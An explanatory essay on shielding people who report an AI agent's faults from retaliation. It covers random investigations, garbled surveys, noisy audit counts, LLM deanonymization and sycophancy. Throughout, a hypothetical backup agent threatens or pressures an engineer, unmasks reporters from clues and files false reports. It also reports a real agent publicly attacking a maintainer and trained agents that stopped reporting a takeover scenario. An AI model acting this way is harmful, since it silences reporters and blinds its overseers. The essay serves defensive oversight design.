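The simple example assumes that an honest agent loses nothing when it is investigated. If it does lose something, more random investigations can discourage honesty. In one variation in the paper's appendix, an honest agent loses 4.5 when investigated and a guilty one loses 10, while misconduct is still worth 5. If the manager investigates 60 per cent of accusations, a guilty agent whose monitor reports it nets an average of 5 − 6 = −1. At a random investigation rate of 10 per cent, an honest agent loses an average of only 0.45, so honesty is better. At 30 per cent, it loses 1.35, so misconduct is better.

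A full restore could have this effect at the backup company if it slowed the agent's other work and lowered its score. The manager can avoid this by making sure an investigation that finds nothing doesn't count against the agent.

Some monitors are also malicious, meaning they gain when the principal investigates an honest agent. An engineer might want the backup agent gone because it has taken over part of her job. Deniability protects monitors who make false accusations as well as those who make true ones, so complaints can then exceed misconduct. Chassang and Padró i Miquel construct a case with uncertain motives in which a new policy reduces the complaint rate from 70 to 30 per cent while misconduct rises from zero to 30 per cent. With a lower λ and more frequent investigations, the new policy looks like an improvement on every count. The minimum from scaling both rates together still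 holds with malicious monitors, which is a good reason to keep λ fixed when comparing policies.

### Garbled answers in a garment factory

Garbling means adding randomness to recorded reports or to investigations so that neither reveals who reported. Random investigations are one form. Chassang and Padró i Miquel also propose garbling a report as the reporter makes it. She privately chooses one of two lotteries. The manager sees only the result and investigates if it is positive. He never learns whether she made an accusation, so he doesn't have to deliberately ignore one.

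Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a version of this at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether a line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The analysis covers 2,143 of these workers and leaves out the rest, mainly because one interviewer had not followed the recording procedure.

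The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or to what they call hard garbling. Under hard garbling, the system recorded every "yes" as "yes". It also recorded "yes" for two in every ten workers, selected beforehand, whatever they answered. The interviewer explained this and checked that the worker had understood. A supervisor who somehow saw a "yes" in the record couldn't know whether the worker had complained.

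| Conduct by a supervisor | Reported under standard direct questions | Increase with garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | About 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | About 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | About 270% |

These increases don't include the answers that the system changed, because the researchers know how often it changed them and can remove their effect:

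share who meant "yes" = (recorded share − 0.2) ÷ 0.8.

Suppose the system records "yes" for 248 of 1,000 workers. The formula gives (0.248 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.06, so 60 workers actually answered "yes". The other 188 recorded "yes" answers come from a fifth of the remaining 940 workers. The manager learns how many workers complained, but any particular recorded "yes" has only a 24 per cent chance of being a real complaint.

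Fixing the number of changed answers in advance makes the estimate much more precise. If the system had instead decided separately for each of the 1,000 workers, with a fixed probability, whether to change the answer, chance alone would typically move the estimate by about 1.6 percentage points. That is as large as the entire rate of physical harassment workers reported when asked directly. But a known number of changed answers in each team protects workers less if the records leak. Boudreau and colleagues accepted the weaker protection because they wanted figures for teams, and because leaks in their study were only a possibility that workers might fear.

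The researchers also tried making friendly conversation for longer before the questions and leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Neither had a clear effect. The longer conversation may have discouraged men from reporting, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Garbling had its largest measured effect on men's reports of threats, which rose by about 12 points, compared with about 3 for women.

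Workers may have understood the protection, or they may simply have responded to a script that told them it was safe to report. About 9 per cent got at least one comprehension question wrong, but treating all their answers as "no" reduced the three increases only to between 3.6 and 3.8 points. Another sensitive question, which everyone answered directly, produced no more complaints from the garbled group, so the script doesn't seem to have made people more open in general. Boudreau and colleagues still consider the question unsettled and suggest repeating the study with the same wording but only one forced "yes" in a hundred.

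Nobody independently measured the true rate of harassment, so some of the extra reports could be false. If ambitious workers were trying to remove their supervisors, the effect should be concentrated among those with enough schooling for promotion, but the researchers found no consistent pattern of that kind. Workers in this study also had little reason to make false reports, since executives received only aggregate results. It is unclear how workers would behave if a recorded "yes" could lead to an investigation of a named supervisor.

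An older technique, randomised response, has respondents roll a die in private and answer "yes" on certain numbers regardless of the truth. They don't have to trust the survey's operators, but a frightened respondent can ignore the die and answer "no". If everyone else does this, a "yes" again identifies a complainant. With hard garbling, the record still contains some "yes" answers even if every worker answers "no". Hard garbling is therefore more suitable for a company that surveys the same people repeatedly, provided they believe the system really changes answers.

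### Testing whether people are keeping quiet

A manager can check for silence more directly by planting faults. He could have someone damage a spare copy of the backup where the engineer will see it, then note whether she reports it. If she reports 6 of 20 planted faults, her reporting rate is about 30 per cent, so if she reports 3 real failures in a quarter, he can estimate that about 10 occurred. With only 20 trials, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 per cent, which would mean between 6 and 25 failures.

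As with real failures, it matters which ones she leaves out, so the planted faults should include some that reflect badly on the agent and some that don't. The agent mustn't be able to recognise a planted fault. The test also raises an ethical problem, because if the agent does threaten people, she may be exposed to a threat over a failure the manager invented.

Another test is to compare reports made through a named channel with those made through an anonymous or garbled one, as Boudreau and colleagues did by assigning workers at random. A large gap suggests that people are withholding reports, though the cause could be shame as well as fear. Asking what people have seen happen to others can also help. Boudreau and colleagues found that in an earlier survey of Bangladeshi garment workers, 20 per cent reported witnessing physical harassment but only 1 per cent reported experiencing it. Several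 people may have witnessed the same incident, so the true rate could be far below 20 per cent.

All of these comparisons need many reporters. A company with one engineer can't make her anonymous by removing her name, and the manager can learn little from a single garbled answer about what she meant. Planted faults are more useful there because the manager can repeat them with the same person.

A sudden fall in reports is worth investigating when other records show no matching fall in failures. It helps to check what changed that week, such as the agent gaining access to the staff chat or the manager announcing that he would investigate every complaint. But if the engineer has been afraid since the agent arrived, she will have filed few reports all along, so there will be no fall to notice.

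One experiment for that case, based on the game, is for the manager to raise the rate of random investigations while leaving the rate after accusations unchanged, so that an investigation reveals less about whether anyone complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that if reports rise before the agent has adapted, at least that much misconduct had been hidden, assuming that there are no malicious reporters and that agents know this. Raising only the rate after accusations tests for malice instead. This makes reporting more dangerous, so if the agent has no other clue to who complained, any new accusations must come from people who want an honest agent investigated.

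These short experiments might work better on an AI agent that doesn't change between updates than on a human official, who can adapt within days. But if the agent reads the same announcement as the engineer, it may adjust its threats immediately.

### Silence without fear of the agent

People also keep quiet for reasons that protection from retaliation doesn't address. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models British hospital staff who believe a whistleblower but don't support her, because giving evidence would expose their own conduct to scrutiny. A second engineer at the backup company might know that the first is right, but also that he himself skipped his own checks for months. Protecting the first engineer's job wouldn't remove the second's reason to keep quiet. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues, modelled on the leniency competition authorities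 offer cartel members.

An overseer can also stop reports by requiring more than one accuser. In the Bangladesh study, an estimated 40 per cent of teams included someone who reported sexual harassment under garbling, but only 8 per cent of those teams had a second person who did. A rule requiring two complaints would have ignored most of the affected teams.

*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) shows how such a rule can also discourage complaints. In the paper's basic model, a judge convicts if the defendant has probably committed at least one of two possible offences, and the punishment is severe. In equilibrium, it takes two accusations to convict, so the offender commits at most one offence. The witness who saw it expects the other witness to have seen nothing. If she accuses the offender, she is therefore likely to be alone, fail to get a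 conviction and face retaliation. Reports become uninformative and offences become frequent. Judging each accusation separately avoids both problems.

AI agents may also stop reporting for a different reason. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as an organisation, with one copy as chief executive and up to eight others as specialists, all sharing one reward. At ten points during training, they ran three scenarios in which agents could report a danger to people outside the group.

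In a scenario about taking control from a human committee, every run at step 50 of training included a report to an independent inspector. From step 100 onward, at most 7 per cent of runs included a report to the inspector or an appeal to the committee. In a scenario where other agents urged them to join a cyberattack, the share of runs with a report fell from 77 per cent to zero. In a third scenario, about a doctored safety report, the share of agents that told the regulator fell from 68 per cent to between 36 and 38, recovered to 68 and ended at 53.

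The agents kept refusing to take part in the wrongdoing. Until late in training, they also reasoned about alerting someone in nearly every cyberattack run. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. If they are right, a company that replaced its engineer with an AI monitor could lose reports even if no one threatened the monitor, and deniability wouldn't bring them back. Planting faults would still reveal the loss, and the company could do it again after every update.

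### Where an AI agent differs from the model's agent

The game assumes that the agent can commit to its threats. A corrupt official can, because he will still be in the village next year and has a reputation to keep. A backup agent may lose its memory when a session ends, or its accounts when an investigation begins. If the engineer knows this, the threat may not frighten her. But software can commit more firmly than a person, for example by scheduling a damaging e-mail that goes out unless the agent cancels it. Whether an AI agent can make a credible threat therefore depends mostly on what it can set up in advance and what the manager can undo.

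The agent in the game also knows the investigation rates and chooses the least burdensome response. A real agent may know neither the rates nor what the engineer fears. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer published its post without threatening him first, so the prospect of an attack couldn't have influenced his decision to reject its code. That prospect could still influence the next maintainer who has to reject an agent's code. An engineer who has read about the attack might keep quiet about a backup agent that would never harm her, and checking that agent's messages for threats wouldn't reveal why.

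In the basic game, the agent sees only whether an investigation occurs. A backup agent with access to the mail server could read the complaint itself, and random investigations would then not protect the engineer. Chassang and Padró i Miquel extend the game to include leaks, but only those that follow from an investigation.

The most important difference may be how much a retaliator loses by retaliating. In the worked example, it loses 20 units for each unit of harm it does. An AI agent can write an accusation or forward a private e-mail and lose almost nothing. The table reduces the retaliator's loss and keeps the rest of the example the same, including an investigation rate of 50 per cent after accusations.

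| Cost to the agent of harm *r* | Highest λ at which she still reports | Investigations needed after no accusation |
|---|---|---|
| 20*r* | 9.69 | 5.2% |
| 2*r* | 2.27 | 22% |
| 0.2*r* | 1.29 | 39% |

If the agent lost nothing by retaliating, the manager would have to investigate on half of all nights, whether or not the engineer complained. These figures assume that the agent can harm the engineer as much as it likes. In the last row, silencing her takes a threat of more than 14, over three times what she gains by reporting.

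Suppose instead that the agent could do her a harm of at most 5. She would then report whenever λ was 4 or less, even if the agent lost nothing by retaliating, and the manager would need to investigate only 12.5 per cent of quiet nights. When the agent loses so little by making threats, limiting what it can do to her or hiding investigations from it helps more than adding random investigations.

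## Keeping reporters unidentified and out of reach

The backup agent can't single out the engineer for retaliation if it doesn't know that she reported it, and it can't retaliate at all if it has no way to contact or harm her. A company has to provide these two protections separately, because either can fail without the other. An agent that doesn't know who complained may threaten the whole team if it can reach them, while an agent that can't reach anyone may still find out who complained.

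Figures on retaliation come from human cases. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation; the range allows for cases where the facts were unclear. Harassment affected 27 to 37 per cent, unjust dismissal 20 to 30 per cent, and death threats at least 13 per cent. About half suffered harm to their careers.

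The people and organisations that retaliated had motives and powers that a backup agent may lack, so the rates don't predict what an agent would do. The rates may not even hold for ordinary human whistleblowers, since Beri and Baker drew their sample from lists of notable cases in which the report had succeeded. The forms of retaliation are more informative, because they differ in what an agent would need to carry them out. It can harass someone with just a message, but it can get her dismissed only if somebody gives it influence over her job.

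Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Beri and Baker think the number is low mainly because anonymous people rarely become famous and because whistleblowers under stress may make poor decisions. Some may also prefer to be publicly named, since retaliation against them is then easier to notice.

### What gives a reporter away

If the engineer leaves her name off a report, the agent may still have four kinds of clue:

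- The text may contain her habits of spelling and phrasing, or a detail such as "when I restored the invoices on Wednesday".
- The timing may match something she did. For example, the report may arrive ten minutes after she opened the log.
- Only certain people had access to the facts.
- The manager's next step may reveal what he has heard. If he suddenly tests the invoice table, someone has probably told him about it.

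A report's anonymity set is the group of people who could feasibly have made it. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) contrasts Edward Snowden, who was one of tens of thousands of technical staff when he leaked documents from the U.S. National Security Agency, with the cases published by a British whistleblowing charity. In most of those cases only a few people knew about the wrongdoing, and sometimes only one did. Software that hides who sent a message does little to protect the only person who could have sent it.

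Using an encrypted messaging app can make a reporter easier to identify. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues give the example of six people with access to a document, only one of whom uses the encrypted messaging app Signal. If the document leaks through Signal, suspicion falls on that person.

An agent can also combine clues to identify a reporter. Suppose the backup company has 40 employees. Six can read the log, three of them opened it on Wednesday, and one of those three then asked for the spare machine. An agent that can see all this has narrowed 40 suspects to one without reading the report.

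An agent that can't tell which of three people reported it can threaten all three. A human boss who dismissed three people to punish one would lose two others he had no quarrel with, but an agent can send three messages with little more effort than one. Threatening all three does increase the risk of exposure, since any of them could report the threat.

The company can easily make reporters harder to identify by sending the restore results to all 40 employees every morning, so that knowing a test failed no longer singles anyone out. This doesn't help when only one person saw or heard something, such as the agent asking an employee for a password.

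### Limiting what an audit reveals

A manager who keeps a complaint confidential can still reveal it by acting on it. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, point out that European law requires confidential reporting channels, but that such rules don't usually limit what an organisation can infer from the auditor's later actions. They propose a way to limit this inference.

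In their model, an auditor repeatedly receives reports about several organisations or teams and chooses one to audit. The audited party sees only the sequence of audits, but it may also know everything else except the report in question, including all the other reports and how the auditor chooses. The backup company, for example, could have an agent at each of 50 sites and a manager who audits one site a night.

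Richter and Kusner use differential privacy, a method of adding randomness so that one person's data has little effect on what others see. Let *R* and *R*′ be two streams of reports that differ by a single report, and let *M*(*R*) be the random sequence of audits that follows from *R*. The guarantee, called (0, δ)-differential privacy, is that for every such pair and every set *A* of possible audit sequences,

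Pr[*M*(*R*) ∈ *A*] ≤ Pr[*M*(*R*′) ∈ *A*] + δ.

Adding or removing one report can't raise the probability of any pattern of audits by more than δ. The zero means the guarantee doesn't also allow that probability to grow by a multiplying factor.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the engineer reported it, and uses the audits to improve its guess. Let *h* be the probability that it guesses "yes" if she did, and *f* the probability that it guesses "yes" if she didn't. Its chance of being right is

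½*h* + ½(1 − *f*) = ½ + ½(*h* − *f*).

Under the guarantee, *h* − *f* is at most δ. With δ = 0.1, an agent that starts at even odds can therefore raise its chance of guessing correctly whether she filed a report by at most 0.05, to 55 per cent. Richter and Kusner prove that the improvement is smaller for any other starting belief. An agent already 90 per cent sure that she hadn't filed one, for example, could reach only 91 per cent.

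### Why noisy counts work better than occasional random audits

The obvious way to get this guarantee is to audit a random site some of the time and the site with the most reports the rest of the time, much as the manager in the intimidation game adds random investigations. With 50 sites and no reports, each site has a 2 per cent chance of an audit. At δ = 0.1, the guarantee allows one report to raise this to at most 12 per cent, so the manager must choose at random at least 90 per cent of the time.

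The manager can't rely less on random choices when the evidence is stronger, because their share is fixed. If only one site has reports, it has the same 12 per cent chance of being chosen whether it has one report or a hundred. He would miss it at least 88 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if he ignored the reports. He may do worse over a long series of audits, because the setting that Richter and Kusner prove safe for any number of audits is 99.8 per cent random.

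This example also shows a weakness in the guarantee. If the agent starts with even odds and its site is audited, the odds that the engineer reported it become 12 to 2, so the agent can be 86 per cent sure. The 55 per cent limit still holds because an audit is unlikely whether or not the engineer made a report, and the agent learns very little when none comes. But an engineer who had heard only about the 0.05 might reasonably feel misled.

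Richter and Kusner add the randomness to running counts instead:

1. The auditor keeps a separate count for each site of reports since its last audit.
2. Before each decision, he adds the new reports and some random noise.
3. He audits the site with the highest noisy count.
4. He restarts that site's count at zero, with fresh noise.

One extra report enters only one of these counts. If that count satisfies the guarantee, the audits do too, since the auditor chooses using only the noisy counts. The noise makes a single report hard to detect, but it doesn't grow as reports accumulate, so a large lead becomes visible.

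At δ = 0.1, Richter and Kusner calculate that each new draw of noise needs a standard deviation of 6.3 reports for a series of 100 decisions and 7.2 for a series of 1,000. Earlier draws still affect the count with decreasing weight, so the total noise on a count that runs for the whole series has a standard deviation of about 10 reports after 100 decisions and 13 after 1,000.

The table applies the 100-decision figure to a single choice among 50 sites, when only one site has any reports.

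| Reports about that site | Chance of auditing it with noisy counts | Chance with partly random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2.5% | At most 12% |
| 20 | About 40% | At most 12% |
| 50 | About 99% | At most 12% |

In a simulation of 1,000 audits, an auditor using noisy report counts did about as well as one who always chose the most-reported target, while one who chose partly at random did much worse. Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits.

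The method seems better suited to a regulator with hundreds of reports than to a manager with one engineer. Under any method that meets the guarantee at δ = 0.1, a single report can raise the chance of an audit by at most 10 percentage points. If the manager wouldn't have ordered an audit without the engineer's report, the report leads to one at most one time in ten.

But the limit applies only to audits that the agent can see. A company usually notices when an auditor arrives, whereas a manager can restore last night's backup on a machine that the agent can't observe. He can do this after every complaint without revealing anything to the agent, and use the noisy counts only for decisions that the agent is bound to notice.

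### Several reports and an honest auditor

The guarantee weakens each time the same person files a report. If she files *k* reports, δ becomes *k*δ, so at δ = 0.1 three reports could improve an observer's guess by up to 0.15. After ten reports the limit is 0.5, which is no protection. To keep the limit at 0.05 for someone who files up to five reports, the auditor would have to set δ to 0.02 and add about five times as much noise.

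The auditor must also be trustworthy, because he sees the original reports. When nobody can trust him, Richter and Kusner suggest randomising each report as the reporter submits it, much as the garbled survey in Bangladesh did with each answer. But this gives the auditor less information. A trusted auditor can read the engineer's full account, ask her questions and add randomness only when choosing what to audit.

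Richter and Kusner warn that their guarantee doesn't cover leaked access logs, reporting channels that aren't anonymous, or audits that are too narrow. For example, if a manager audits a site at random but asks only about Tuesday's invoices, people there can tell that someone reported those invoices, which the random choice of site was supposed to hide.

### Recognising an author from the text

A trusted manager might still forward a complaint to a system that the agent can read, and removing the engineer's name may not be enough. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify who wrote a single text without web access, a list of candidates or other writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 per cent of 15,136 peer reviews that had never been public, all from a 2020 machine-learning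 conference, and the account behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments.

A model needs to know a person's other writing to identify them from a text. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the right person for 69 per cent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but for only 2 per cent of those by people who hadn't posted there. An earlier model, Opus 5.5, was given 91 stories by writers it didn't know and identified none of them. Longer texts were also easier to attribute.

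An engineer who publishes little may still be identifiable to an agent with access to the company's e-mail, which could have years of her writing and only three suspects. Desai and colleagues deliberately withheld this advantage from their models. Nobody seems to have measured how well agents do with it, though the task is probably much easier.

Facts can identify a person, as writing style can. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their real identities. After the researchers removed those links and other direct identifiers, an agent with web search correctly identified 67 per cent of the users, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. Lermen and colleagues caution that these people were easier to find than most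 users who hide their names.

The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. From 33 transcripts, the agent appeared to identify nine people correctly, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

Automatic redaction often leaves such facts in place. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that a commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74 per cent of the information in a medical dataset.

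Having another model rewrite the report helps somewhat. Desai and colleagues asked a model to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. Correct attributions fell from about 41 to 15 per cent for a set of private peer reviews. They fell only from 35 to 31 per cent for Opus 5.5 on research papers, whose subject matter still pointed to their authors. Rewriting the engineer's sentences won't conceal that only she restored the invoices on Wednesday.

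A tool could warn her about such details before she sends the report. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a system that tries to infer who wrote a text and then guides the writer towards safer wording. The company shouldn't give this job to the backup agent, or to anything that shares its memory.

### Keeping the agent away from reports and reporters

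The safest course is to store reports where the agent can't read them. This is easy to get wrong at the backup company, because the agent's job is to copy the company's data. If the complaints are in a database it copies, it has access to all of them. They need to be on a separate system with its own backups, or encrypted with a key the agent can't use. The same applies to the manager's mailbox and the records of who opened which log.

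If the manager has to pass something on to the agent, he can briefly describe the fault in his own words instead of forwarding the engineer's. He can also delay any visible response and deal with several reports together. If three engineers take turns on the night shift, a correction the next morning points to whoever was on duty. When corrections are made only every second Friday, any of the three could have reported the fault.

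But customers need a working backup before Friday. The manager can make a new copy at once with another tool, out of the agent's sight, and still wait until the usual day to correct the agent.

The remaining measures limit what the agent could do if it identified her anyway:

- It shouldn't be able to message engineers directly. It can post technical questions to a shared queue that someone else checks.
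- It shouldn't control their shifts, performance scores, passwords or mail settings.
- It shouldn't have open access to the internet, where it could contact her through a false account or publish an attack on her.

These measures should cover all engineers from the start. If the manager blocks the agent's messages to one engineer the day after a complaint, he reveals to the agent that she made it. Keeping the measures in place permanently also helps when only one person could have complained and the manager has no realistic way to hide who she is.

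Harm can also come through other people. Ahmed-Rengers et al. note that junior colleagues may turn on a whistleblower if they think managers approve, and stress that the main obstacles are often institutional rather than technical. An agent with no access to the engineer could still complain about her to someone who decides her promotion. The agent needs some way to answer an accusation, but it can dispute the facts without knowing who reported them.

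### What these protections cost

A report that protects its author usually contains less information. "A restore failed this month" identifies nobody, but the manager can't tell from it which restore to repeat. Adding randomness to the text has a similar drawback. Xin and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced some of the risk but made the text much less useful.

Follow-up questions are also harder if the manager doesn't know whom to ask. A lawyer or security officer outside the agent's reach could keep the engineer's name and relay questions to her. Beri and Baker recommend letting people report through a lawyer or an anonymous online platform. An intermediary lets the manager get missing details, but is another person who could reveal her identity.

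False reports are harder to test when nobody can check the reporter's motives or past accuracy. The number of reports can be large even when many reporters are identified. Beri and Baker cite figures from the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers. They also warn that organisations have less reason to obey the rules if false reports often lead to penalties. An agent could likewise have less reason to obey the rules if it gets corrected however well it works.

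The agent might even write false reports to waste the manager's time or discredit the channel. Style would be poor evidence of who wrote them. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users and later to say who had written the imitations. It attributed at least one of two imitations to the intended person for 45 per cent of the accounts that it knew well and could already identify. Only a model judged these imitations, so they might not fool the engineer's colleagues. A trusted intermediary could confirm that a report came from a staff member without telling the manager which one.

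The agent also loses information it could use to improve. If the manager corrects it without giving a reason, it may change the wrong thing. It might learn that logging errors leads to corrections, and so log fewer errors.

The manager can often avoid this by confirming the fault independently of the engineer. If a full restore shows that the invoice table is empty, he can give the agent that result without mentioning a complaint. This works for faults that a test can reproduce, but if the agent privately asked one engineer for her password, any explanation would reveal that she reported it. The manager would then have to choose between explaining the correction and protecting her, and he should ask her before he explains anything.

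## When disputing a report becomes manipulation

Before the manager corrects the agent, he needs to know whether the engineer is right. She may have tried to open Tuesday's backup with last month's decryption key and concluded that a good copy was useless. She may also want the agent gone, like the malicious monitors in the intimidation game. If the agent can't dispute her report, the manager may penalise it for honest work. But an agent that can dispute a false report can also try to talk her out of a true one. Suppose it sends her one of these replies:

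- "The restore used the wrong key. Here is the record."
- "You have been wrong before."
- "Reporting this will delay your promotion."

The reply about the key looks like a fair objection, and the one about her promotion looks like a threat. The remark about past mistakes could be an attempt to unsettle her or useful information.

### Agents that give in too easily

Language models often have the opposite fault, sycophancy, a tendency to agree with people even when the people are wrong. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking "are you sure?" reversed an average of 46 per cent of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

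Models differ greatly in how often they give in when challenged. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) challenged three small, older models without giving them new information and found sycophancy rates of 38.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 10.7 per cent for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.8 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. All three agreed with a wrong opinion more often when it was expressed over several rounds than when it was expressed once, so an engineer who keeps repeating a complaint may win the agent's agreement without being right.

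Reversing an answer is good when the first answer was wrong, so *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates regressive sycophancy, where a model moves from a correct answer to a wrong one, from progressive sycophancy, where it moves from a wrong answer to a correct one. Suppose two backup agents each make 100 statements, 80 of them correct, and each agent reverses 28 after an engineer challenges every one. The first agent reverses 16 correct statements and 12 wrong ones, which leaves it with 76 correct. The second reverses 8 correct statements and all 20 wrong ones, which leaves it with 92 correct.

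Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven frontier models, comparing each challenge with an identical conversation that lacked it. Some challenges asserted the opposite answer and others only expressed doubt. A model's rank on one kind barely predicted its rank on the other, so an agent that withstands "are you sure?" may still give in to "this backup failed". When models could answer only yes or no, challenges also made them more likely to answer "no". A manager who asks whether the backup worked and then doubts the answer might get a "no" just because they expressed doubt.

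Letting the agent reason before it answers may help. *Not One Belief* (2026), which studied short factual answers, found that uninformative challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the balance between these effects depends on how much a model can write before answering, and with enough room even an uninformative challenge can prompt it to correct itself. This suggests that the backup agent should reopen the log before it replies. Making it more stubborn would be a poor substitute. *Room to Reconsider* cites an analysis linking the internal pattern behind sycophancy to reduced agreement with users who are right.

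An agent that gives in too easily also passes errors on to the manager, because its agreement looks like confirmation. Suppose 70 per cent of the engineer's complaints are right and the agent concedes 95 per cent of those. If it also concedes 46 per cent of her mistaken complaints, 83 per cent of the complaints it concedes are right. If it concedes only 10 per cent of the mistaken ones, that figure rises to 96 per cent. If it concedes every complaint, the figure is 70 per cent, the same as if the manager had not heard from the agent. The company can measure both concession rates by planting complaints, half of them true and half false.

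### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most accounts under three headings. The table applies them to the agent's replies.

| Manipulation as | "Wrong key, here is the record" | "You have been wrong before" | "It will delay your promotion" |
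|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, through hidden influence | No | Only if the agent hides what it is doing | No |
| Trickery | No, if the record is genuine and complete | Yes, if she comes to doubt herself too much | Only if it is untrue |
| Pressure | No | Only if it shames her into silence | Yes |

One influential version of the bypassing account, from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The remark about promotion is open, so it doesn't count as manipulation under this definition. Neither do nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which most people would call manipulative. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would include too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking and dressing well for an interview. It could still miss the remark about promotion, because the engineer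 has rational grounds for caring about her career.

On the trickery account, manipulation gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. This explains how a true remark can manipulate. If the engineer has been wrong in 3 reports out of 200, reminding her of those three may make her doubt her judgement far more than she should. The encyclopedia gives gaslighting as an example of this kind of trickery. But if reporting really would delay her promotion, the agent doesn't trick her by saying so.

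The pressure account covers that case. It treats manipulation as attaching a bad consequence to a choice without quite forcing the person to choose otherwise, as when a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. If the consequence is so bad that no reasonable person would accept it, the influence is coercion. The manager doesn't need to decide which of the two applies, because he loses the report either way.

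Some philosophers combine the accounts and define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This covers both suspect replies but doesn't explain what they have in common. Klenk proposes that a manipulator disregards whether the method of influence reveals reasons to the other person. His account suits software well because it doesn't require a plan to deceive. An agent trained to reduce complaints might send whatever reply had ended complaints in the past. The difficulty is that a delayed promotion is a reason to keep quiet, though not a reason to think that the backup worked, and only reasons of the second kind help the manager.

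Manipulating the engineer is objectionable even when the agent is right about the backup. Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. A practical objection is that an engineer who drops a mistaken report to protect her promotion will probably also keep quiet about the next real failure.

### Definitions for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* discusses incentive, intent, covertness and harm as possible parts of a definition. None of them reliably separates the agent's legitimate replies to a report from its manipulative ones.

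An agent that loses points whenever the manager corrects it gains from any reply that stops a report, so a truthful reply about the key can serve the same incentive as a dishonest one.

An AI system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A truthful objection can also be planned, but the paper describes a way to look for intent by changing the effect of a system's actions and seeing whether its behaviour adapts. The company could test this by arranging for the engineer's reports to stop leading to corrections. If the agent then stopped mentioning her past mistakes but kept pointing out wrong keys, the remarks about her mistakes were probably meant to prevent corrections.

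*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests an easier approach for lawyers, which is to attribute intention to an AI system based on its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions or foreseeable effects. A company that relied on foreseeable effects wouldn't have to establish what happened inside the agent.

Covertness means that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence her. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* regards it as a likely requirement for manipulation. If she is aware of the influence, the paper calls it persuasion when she accepts it and coercion when she doesn't. The remark about promotion would then be coercion. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful indicator but warns against relying on it, because guilt trips are often obvious to their targets.

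Harm is the least helpful of the four here. Under one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. By that standard, the record of the wrong key might harm the engineer by embarrassing her, while a manipulative reply might spare her the embarrassment of filing a false report. Most of the harm from a suppressed report falls on the customers who lose their data.

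### Four questions about a reply

The manager needs questions he can answer about a message without knowing what the agent intended. These four are useful, though a message can pass any one of them and still be manipulative.

*Does it offer evidence about the backup that someone can check?* The record of the key does, but the other two replies don't mention the backup. But the agent could truthfully show that the first restore used the wrong key while leaving out that a second restore, with the right key, also failed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives a similar example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes.

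*Would it work equally well if the report were true?* If the backup really had failed, the engineer could try the right key and see that it had, so the record would be less likely to change her mind. The remark about promotion works either way. If it makes her withdraw 40 per cent of her true reports and 40 per cent of her false ones, the manager learns nothing about the backup from a withdrawal. Some threats are an exception because they only work against mistaken reporters. "If you report this, I will show everyone that you used the wrong key" has little force if she used the right one, but it is still a threat.

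One test is whether the agent could show its message to the manager unchanged. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, similarly treats influence as a red flag if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it or if it would upset the person who discovered it. Most agents would have trouble defending the remark about promotion to a manager who wanted honest reports. But the test can fail, because a manager who wanted fewer complaints might be pleased with the remark. Nagging can also pass, since each of fifty polite messages may look harmless until someone reads them together.

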